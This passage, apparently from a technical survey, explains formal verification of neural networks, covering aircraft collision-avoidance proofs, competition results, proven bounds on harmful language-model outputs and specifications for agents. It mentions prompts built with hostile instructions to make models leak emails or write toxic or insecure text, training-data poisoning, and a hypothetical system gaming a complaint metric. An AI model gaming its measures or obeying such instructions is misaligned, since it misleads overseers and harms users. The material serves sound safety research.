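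A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to it. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

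Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to track the range of each quantity. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. As in the range-tracking example in the first section, this bound is true but too weak, because the method treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. The problem is worse in a deep network, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

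Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, the first ReLU is 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1.

Splitting works because a ReLU passes its input on unchanged if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. But the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, meaning one whose input could have either sign, so *k* undecided neurons can give up to 2^*k* cases. Ten undecided neurons give at most 1,024 cases, while 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

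### Why no method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check whether a given input breaks the rule, but no known method always finds such an input, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an annual comparison of verification tools for neural controllers, cites this result and adds that existing methods still do not work on very large networks.

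The proof of NP-completeness turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT, the solver must choose true or false for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions all hold, each of them like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can compute that condition as

1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*),

which is 0 when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 otherwise. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. The formula *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), for example, is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every puzzle of this type, and no known program is.

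NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. The yearly verification competition VNN-COMP includes 100 networks made from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

### Tighter bounds and fewer branches

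Tools avoid most of the 2^*k* cases by starting from better bounds than plain ranges. For *z* between −1 and 1, the straight line (*z* + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(*z*). Applying it to both neurons in the example gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no branches. This method, linear bound propagation, passes formulas instead of ranges from layer to layer, so it keeps some of the information about how neurons depend on each other.

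Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim. An example is *y* = ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(*z* − 0.5), with *z* again between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.5. To bound *y* from above, the tool needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. For the second, it can use any line *a*(*z* − 0.5) with *a* between 0 and 1. The best choice, *a* = 0.5, gives *y* ≤ 0.75. If the engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 0.6, the tool has to split the problem into cases, here by the sign of *z*. When *z* is negative, both ReLUs are 0 and so is *y*. When *z* is positive, the first ReLU equals *z*, and choosing *a* = 1 gives *y* ≤ *z* − (*z* − 0.5) = 0.5. The tool doesn't need to split the second case again, even though the sign of *z* − 0.5 is still undecided there.

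Branch and bound repeats these two steps. The tool computes a bound and stops if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise, it splits a neuron or a range of inputs and computes a new bound for each part. The strongest tool in the competition, α,β-CROWN, works this way. It automatically adjusts slopes such as *a* to tighten the bounds and does much of the computation on graphics processors.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

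Developers can also make the proof easier by training the network differently. A bound on the worst output is a function of the network's weights, so training can reduce the bound along with the ordinary error. The resulting network tends to have fewer undecided neurons and tighter bounds.

Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a simulated robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states. One tool, CORA, took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets. A second tool took 135 and 22 seconds respectively, and a third could verify only the controller trained on sets.

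This kind of training makes image classifiers considerably less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers trained for verification. One labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When a similar network had to withstand changes of 8 steps, its ordinary accuracy was 57.2% and its proven accuracy 35.5%. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 2,994 of 60,000 images.

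### Randomised smoothing

Another method works with networks of any size but gives up certainty. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of its input, adds random noise to each, and takes the decision that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network chooses action A on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that A then remains the most common choice for every input within a distance of

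σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies.

Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, all the copies on which the network chooses A lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the input moves straight towards the other side. After a move of length *d*, the share of copies on which the network chooses A falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). This share reaches one half when *d* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

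The system estimates *p* by sampling because its exact value is unknown. If the network chooses A on all of 1,000 noisy copies, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.62. If the network chooses A on all of 100,000 copies, the distance rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends the guarantee by only about half.

The confidence level applies to each decision separately. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so at 99.9% confidence an average of up to 36 guarantees an hour could be false. The guarantee also applies only to the majority decision of the noisy copies, and it does not show that action A was right. Finding the majority decision takes thousands of runs of the network.

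### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case for verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards it. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools settled all 186. They proved that the property holds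 in 139 problems and found inputs that violate it in the other 47. A deliberately simple tool that searches for violations and computes linear bounds, but never branches, settled only 92.

These proofs concern one advisory at a time, so they do not show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. A proof of that would also have to include how the aircraft moves, how the pilot reacts and what the network advises next.

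### From one decision to a whole trajectory

The usual method computes reachable sets, each of which contains every state the machine could be in at a given moment. The tool takes a set of possible starting states and bounds the commands the network could give from them. It then bounds the states those commands could lead to, and repeats the process for each step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the machine cannot enter that region from any of those starting states within the period covered.

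Loose bounds do much more damage here than in a single decision. Suppose a machine starts at a position between −1 and 1, and at every step its controller commands a move halfway back to zero. A tool that tracks only ranges finds that the first command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and concludes that the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the computed range is ±58, while the true one is ±0.001. Practical tools therefore use formulas that express how the command depends on the state, and they split the starting set into smaller pieces.

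Sasaki and colleagues report results from four such tools on 12 simulated systems. All four took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down. A quadrotor drone was much harder to verify. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height, while CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the range of each of the six uncertain starting values was a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original set. No tool has yet verified a spacecraft-docking controller, although it behaves well in simulations.

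The controllers in these tests have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

### What the aircraft proofs assume

One of the 12 systems, VerticalCAS, is a version of the collision-avoidance problem with advisories about climbing and descending. Each of its nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must remain more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds.

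| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot uses the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot uses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The model assumes that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed, that the intruder flies level and that the pilot obeys every advisory immediately. It also assumes that the networks receive the exact altitude, climb rate and time remaining. If an altimeter could be wrong by up to 25 feet, the proof would have to hold for every reading within 25 feet of the true altitude.

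The results at 22.5 feet per second depend heavily on which accelerations the pilot chooses. For most advisories, the pilot can choose between three accelerations each second, which allows up to 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. Checking them all takes too much computation for some of the tools, so the table covers only two fixed ways of choosing. The second picks the worst acceleration at each step, which is a severe test but does not check every sequence.

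The violations in the last two rows would occur with any network. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and immediately accelerates upwards at this rate will be only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later. At 28.5 feet per second, even the highest starting position is too low to avoid a violation.

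The successful proofs also don't cover the most dangerous moment, when the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. A near collision in this model requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well as 100 feet vertically. The test begins 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation and ends 15 seconds before.

A small change to the model can reverse the result. Three tools proved that a neural controller brings a pendulum into a required range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for another half-second. They modeled the controller as the problem specifies, with its command updated every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails to meet the requirement.

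A camera is harder to model than an altimeter because no simple formula separates realistic images from unrealistic ones. Ladner and colleagues describe one way to handle this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The researchers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems about it. In 59 cases, they proved that the steering command stays close to that of a simpler controller. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet runway if the generator cannot produce images of one.

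### Guarantees without a time limit

Reachable sets usually cover a fixed period, such as five or ten seconds. A barrier certificate can remove the time limit. It is a function *B* of the machine's state that meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
- *B* is positive at every unsafe state.
- Whenever *B* is zero or negative, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

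A machine that starts with *B* at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. In the example where the distance from zero halves at every step, suppose any position beyond ±2 is unsafe. The function *B* = |*x*| − 1 meets all three conditions, and checking a single step is enough to prove that the machine will always stay safe.

The hard part is finding a suitable *B*. Developers can train a neural network to represent it, and a verifier can then check the conditions. The conditions must hold at every state, so a single exception invalidates the certificate. The 2026 competition included 12 networks of this kind, for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers. The best tools proved six correct and found exceptions in the other six.

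Another set of problems concerned a drone's stability. The certificate for these is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the drone settles. Two tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. However, the researchers had replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply to that network and do not limit how far it is from the real drone.

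### How large a network tools can verify

The problems in VNN-COMP concern individual decisions rather than whole trajectories, so the networks can be much larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, which settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track in 2026.

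| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
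| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. The largest network in the table was not difficult to verify, but more than a third of the problems for tiny transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, remained unsettled. This is partly because the organisers of the transformer test had removed the problems that a simpler method could solve, and partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

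The set of inputs a proof covers matters at least as much as the network. For the image classifiers, the set contains one photograph and tiny changes to it, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. In another test, for robots that recognise objects indoors, the proofs cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speeds and positions, but only because the network has five inputs. No result in the competition combines a large network, a broad range of realistic images and a long trajectory, as a proof about a self-driving car would need to.

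### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs, so it can report a false result even when its method is sound. When a tool reports a violation, the competition's organisers can check it by running the network on the input the tool provides. They have no such check for a proof, so they treat it as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In 2026, the organisers penalised at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools. One tool had 955 penalised answers, mainly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The published totals combine false proofs with faulty or missing counterexamples, so they do not show how often a tool "proved" something untrue.

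The scoring also does not distinguish proofs from good guesses. A tool called SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author says this method is not sound. Yet it got full marks on two sets of problems, including the one on the taxiing controller, and the organisers accepted 115 of its answers about ACAS Xu as proofs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 94% likely to be right. That may be reasonable for a contest, but 94% confidence is far too low for a collision-avoidance system.

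Tests with known answers, such as the networks made from logic puzzles, give better evidence. Another such test, SoundnessBench, uses networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this test, and another tool, NeuralSAT, received eight. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but the designers of the vision transformer test had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound tools.

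Coding agents have made this question more pressing. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with no penalties. A long-term aim of the competition is to require every tool to output its full proof. A much simpler program could then check each step, and it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of every operation. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

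Rounding errors rarely matter when a proof leaves a wide margin. The network in the first example never exceeds 1, so a proof that it stays below 1.5 would survive any plausible rounding error, but a proof that it never exceeds 1 might not. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the rule with no tolerance when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding errors in their bounds. Proofs from the other tools apply to an idealised network, so an engineer who relies on them has to leave a margin large enough to cover the difference from the real one.

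## Proven bounds on what a language model will output

An ordinary language model gives almost every text some chance of appearing, so a verifier cannot prove that its output always lies in a permitted set, as it could for a steering controller. The verifier can instead try to prove an upper bound on the probability of a bad text. The bound holds even if the search used to compute it misses most of the ways the model can fail, whereas an estimate from importance sampling may then be far too low. But the bound may be too loose to be useful.

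### Exploring the tree of answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree that starts from the empty answer and adds a token at each branch. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses this tree to compute proven bounds on the probability that an answer is safe.

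The BEAVER program repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved partial answer and runs the model on it once to get the probability of every possible next token. If a token ends the answer, the failure detector labels the complete answer as safe or a violation. The other tokens produce longer partial answers, which stay unresolved for now.

Suppose the first token is "No" with probability 0.9, "Yes" with probability 0.08, and something else with probability 0.02. If it is "No", the answer ends there with probability 0.95, and that complete answer is safe. If it is "Yes", the answer ends there with probability 0.5, and that complete answer is a violation.

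| Runs of the model | Partial answer expanded | Safe | Violation | Unresolved | Bounds on the probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The empty answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No" | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.855 to 1 |
| 3 | "Yes" | 0.855 | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.105 | 0.855 to 0.96 |

The lower bound on the probability of a safe answer is the total probability of the answers labelled safe, which counts every unresolved answer as a violation. The upper bound adds the total probability of the unresolved partial answers, which counts them all as safe. The true probability lies between the two bounds because every possible answer either already has a label or continues exactly one unresolved partial answer. The continuations of a partial answer have the same total probability as the partial answer, provided that the model always stops eventually.

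Expanding a partial answer divides its probability among its continuations without changing the total. Once a complete answer is labelled, its probability no longer counts as unresolved. The interval can therefore narrow but never widen, and a tester who stops early still has valid bounds. To save time, BEAVER follows at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step and counts the probability of the rest as permanently unresolved.

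BEAVER can take a shortcut with some detectors. If every answer that begins with "Yes" is a violation, BEAVER can discard the whole 0.08 without running the model on "Yes", and the upper bound falls to 0.92. In an example from Suresh and colleagues, a model must list the files in a directory with a shell command, without using the delete command or certain others. After eight runs of the model without the shortcut, BEAVER places the probability of a safe answer between 0.58 and 0.91, whereas five runs with the shortcut bring the upper bound down to 0.83.

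Suresh and colleagues also prove that expanding the most likely partial answer first is the quickest way to leave none with a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Any method that explores the tree by expanding partial answers must expand every one above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. Fewer than 1/ε partial answers of any one length can have a probability above ε, so with ε = 0.001, answers of up to 32 tokens need fewer than 32,000 runs of the model. The researchers allowed 2,500, which was enough for more than nine in ten prompts.

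### Results on five models

The experiments tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model completed an email address, and any of 3,294 real addresses from the energy company Enron counted as a violation. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program from just before an insecure line, and pattern-matching rules looked for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finished a provocative sentence, and a classifier checked the answer after every token. Each prompt also contained instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

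Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of the answers are violations, and safe if it proves that at least 90% are not. The table adds up the results for the five models, each with 300 prompts per task. The last column compares BEAVER with another method that gives sound bounds, which draws random answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones.

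| Task | Longest answer | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided | Risky prompts found, relative to the sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | About the same |
| Code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many |

The large gain on toxicity comes partly from the shortcut, which removes every continuation of a toxic beginning at once. Sampling has to find those continuations one by one and gains nothing when it draws the same answer twice. On privacy, both methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model.

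A model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. BEAVER proved 54 of the toxicity prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 281 for Gemma-3-12B, but on the code task it proved 103 and 117 prompts risky, respectively.

For a threshold as high as 10%, a random test is nearly as conclusive as a proof. At least 68% of Gemma's answers to the average toxicity prompt were toxic. At that rate, about 20 of 30 random answers would be toxic. A model with a true rate of 10% or less would produce 20 or more toxic answers in fewer than one in a trillion such tests. Generating the 30 answers takes at most 960 runs of the model, compared with the 595 that BEAVER used on average for Gemma.

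### Why many prompts stay undecided

A bad beginning can be enough to show that every answer starting with it is unsafe. But BEAVER has to follow a safe answer to its end, because the model may still add something bad. When answers are long, the probability is spread over too many versions for it to follow.

Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step and all its answers are safe. After ten tokens, each partial answer has a probability of 1/1,024, just below the tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER would stop after 1,023 runs with no complete answer, and its bounds would still be 0 and 1. Following every answer to 32 tokens would take about 4 billion runs.

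Refusals cause the same difficulty in practice. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. On the toxicity task, 301 of 500 reasoning samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved the answer safe after one of these and risky after nine. It did not settle the other 291, because a refusal can take so many forms.

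Reducing the number of undecided prompts takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300, but raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

A prompt that BEAVER proves safe may still lead to a violation in up to one answer in ten, which is far too often if the violation would be catastrophic. To prove a rate below one in 100,000, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.001% of the probability unresolved, but on the code and toxicity tasks, the branches it drops to save time account for about 2% by themselves. Random testing gives a tighter limit if the tester accepts a small chance of error. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for 78 full-length answers, and if all of them passed, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 4%.

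A developer can tighten the bounds by changing how the model chooses tokens. When Suresh and colleagues limited Qwen3-4B to the 20 most likely tokens at each step and made it favour the most likely of those more strongly, the number of undecided code prompts fell from 144 to 9. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) also verify text generation restricted to the most likely tokens in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. These proofs are useful if the developer releases the model with the same restriction. Users who can change the settings can bring back outputs that the proofs did not cover.

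The probabilities can also vary slightly between runs. Two runs of BEAVER with the same prompts and settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts, because the software that ran the model returned slightly different numbers. As with controllers, rounding may change a verdict that depends on a narrow margin.

### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To make a claim about many prompts, Suresh and colleagues defined a distribution of prompts and drew 300 from it at random. The privacy distribution paired each of 50 requests with 200 versions of the hostile instructions, for a total of 10,000 prompts.

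The number of risky prompts in such a sample behaves like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a biased coin. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of biases that fit the count. The lower end of a 95% interval is the bias at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Gemma-3-12B had the fewest risky privacy prompts of the five models, 145 out of 300, and its interval runs from 42.6% to 54.1%. So for each model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial privacy contexts in this distribution are risky. The lower bound is at least 27% for code, and for toxicity it ranges from 14% to 90% depending on the model.

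The proof about each prompt is exact, so the 95% confidence level reflects only the chance involved in sampling prompts. But the upper end of the interval does not limit the true share of risky prompts, because the count leaves out undecided ones. Gemma's interval for code runs from 33% to 45%, based on 117 risky prompts. Another 124 were undecided, and if all of those were risky, the share in the sample would be 80%. A tester who wants an upper limit has to count the undecided prompts as risky.

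As with ordinary failure rates, the result depends on the distribution of prompts. All the hostile instructions in the privacy task were variations on one invented role with 20 optional extra sentences, so the 42% doesn't apply to ordinary users or other kinds of attack. Even if none of the 300 prompts had been risky, up to about 1% of the distribution still could be.

### Proving that a rare failure is possible

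BEAVER's search order is the best for resolving likely answers, but it can leave a very unlikely violation unexplored. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) looks for such violations and proves only a lower bound on the probability of harm. It compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm, similar to the refusal direction described earlier. The search then favours partial answers that are fairly probable and close to this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but each one it finds still adds its exact probability to the bound.

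In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, random sampling found no harmful answers within a budget of 1,000 tokens, which put an upper limit of about 26% on their probability. With the same budget, the search proved lower bounds between about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, except at the most cautious sampling setting, where it also found no harmful answers. The true probability could therefore be almost anything between those lower bounds and 26%. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ has little practical meaning. In another experiment, with a small Llama model, the bound reached about one in 750,000, which could matter for a common request.

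Suresh and colleagues ran their own version of this method on 50 prompts per task for two models, with roughly the same budget as BEAVER. Their version proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in every case, for example 20 compared with BEAVER's 47 for Gemma on toxicity, and the method cannot prove any prompt safe. However, the comparison used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

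A similar search can measure how readily a model repeats its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) follows the most likely partial answers that stay within a set number of changes from a given passage. The total probability of the answers it finds is a lower bound on the risk of copying, but this bound may be zero if the search discards every partial answer that leads to the passage.

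### Certificates based on samples

Most other certificates for language models use random samples throughout, so they hold only with a stated confidence, but they can cover longer and more varied outputs. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues bound the probability of unbiased answers to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, 2025) bound the probability of a catastrophic response over a distribution of whole conversations, which are far too long for BEAVER. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2026) predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one.

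Other work gives guarantees against an adversary. In *Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues bound how likely a specialised system, such as a customer-service bot, is to answer outside its subject when someone tries to make it do so. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers attackers who tamper with training data. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. If the winning token is ten votes ahead of a harmful one, an attacker who has corrupted four parts can't make the harmful one win, because each corrupted part can change only one model's vote, which closes the gap by at most two. This guarantee does not show that the winning token is harmless.

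### The detector and the agent's surroundings

All these bounds on harm depend on the failure detector. In three of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the detector flagged any answer containing one of three listed terms, so it would count a refusal that mentioned one of those terms as harmful. In an earlier version of the BEAVER experiments, raising the toxicity classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one Llama model from 243 to 201 out of 318. The proofs were equally sound at both thresholds but used different definitions of toxicity.

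*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses statistical methods to allow for a judge's mistakes by comparing its labels with human ones, and warns that the resulting certificate inherits any bias in the human labels. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because most of the difficulty lies in the task. A thousand runs, five on each of 200 tasks, may therefore provide little more evidence than 200 independent runs. The method allows for this by resampling whole tasks, and in one case 13 test tasks were too few for any certificate.

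*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) comes closer to an agent's actions by using 1,000 trials to bound the results of one step, the agent's choice among the available tools. Its judge's verdicts matched people's on 93% of 200 audited outcomes, and correcting the mistakes found in the audit moved the bounds by up to 0.05 in two of the tests.

It is harder to bound what an agent will do over a complete job. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step of an agent's work depends on what came before, so statistical bounds that assume independent trials do not apply to the steps. A tester can instead treat each complete trajectory as one trial, but then needs many trajectories.

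BEAVER could bound the probability that a file-managing agent's next command is a deletion, given everything the agent has read so far. Whether the files have a backup depends on the disk, which is outside the model. The results that the agent's tools will return also come from outside the model, and they become part of its next prompt. Even if a verifier could prove that the chance of a disastrous command is at most 1% in every context the agent might reach, a 100-step job could still go wrong 63% of the time.

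## Proofs about an agent's actions and their effects on the world

Whether a delete command is harmless or ruinous depends on whether the disk has a good backup. A proof about an agent's effects on the world therefore needs a specification that covers more than the agent's output. Writing that specification is often harder than proving that the agent meets it.

### Why "never cause harm" is not a specification

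A verifier needs terms with exact definitions. In the collision-avoidance proofs, a violation meant that two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically, which a computer can check by subtracting two numbers. "Harm" has no such definition. Whether deleting someone's photographs harms them, for example, depends on whether they wanted to keep them. Defining harm as leaving someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing does not solve the problem, because a checker would still have to know what would have happened otherwise and what the people affected care about.

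*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. The developer could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the network's beliefs. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm, though people will still disagree about some cases.

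Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. This may work until a system starts to optimise the measure, for example by making the complaint form hard to find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A whole system's requirements are sometimes easier to specify than those of its parts. For example, nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but the requirement that a car never touch a pedestrian can be stated in terms of positions.

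### Christiano's ways round the problem

In his 2018 essay, Christiano suggested three ways to use verification without a written definition of catastrophe. All three assume an overseer (a person, possibly helped by AI systems) who can recognise a catastrophe when they see one.

His first suggestion was to train a model of the overseer's judgement and use it as the specification. Developers then have to trust this model instead, but it can be much slower than the agent because they need it only during verification. Verification would give the faster agent the reliability of the slow model.

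The second suggestion was to build up trust in steps. If developers trust a model of how one person answers simple questions, they also have reason to trust a stronger overseer made of many copies of that model working together on the parts of a harder question. Verification could compress this slow group into one fast model, which would become the building block for the next step. The first step still needs a specification, which Christiano hoped to make manageable by starting with weak models or a narrow range of questions.

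His third suggestion does not require a specification. A verifier can search a larger set of attacks that includes impossible ones (see the first section). An ordinary failure detector labels only real behaviour, so developers would have to extend it to the impossible cases. If no attack in the larger set triggered the extended detector, no real input could cause a failure that the original detector would flag.

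Christiano found none of these satisfactory on its own. One reader objected that verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas here each consultation means running a resource-intensive overseer. The reader guessed that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training the model, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano replied that verification might add little overhead if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard to learn.

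Neither had measurements, but later results give the reader some support. In the 2026 verification competition, the specification was an exact formula that took very little computation to evaluate, yet the best tool failed to settle more than a third of the problems about tiny transformers.

### A proof that ignores the model

An agent built on a language model affects the world only through the commands it issues, and a small, ordinary program can examine each command before it runs. Proving properties of that program instead of the network is much easier, and the proof holds whatever the model writes.

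Take the rule "no deletion before a confirmed backup". The most common formal language for such rules is temporal logic, which is designed for statements about the order of events. For one folder the rule is

¬delete **W** backup,

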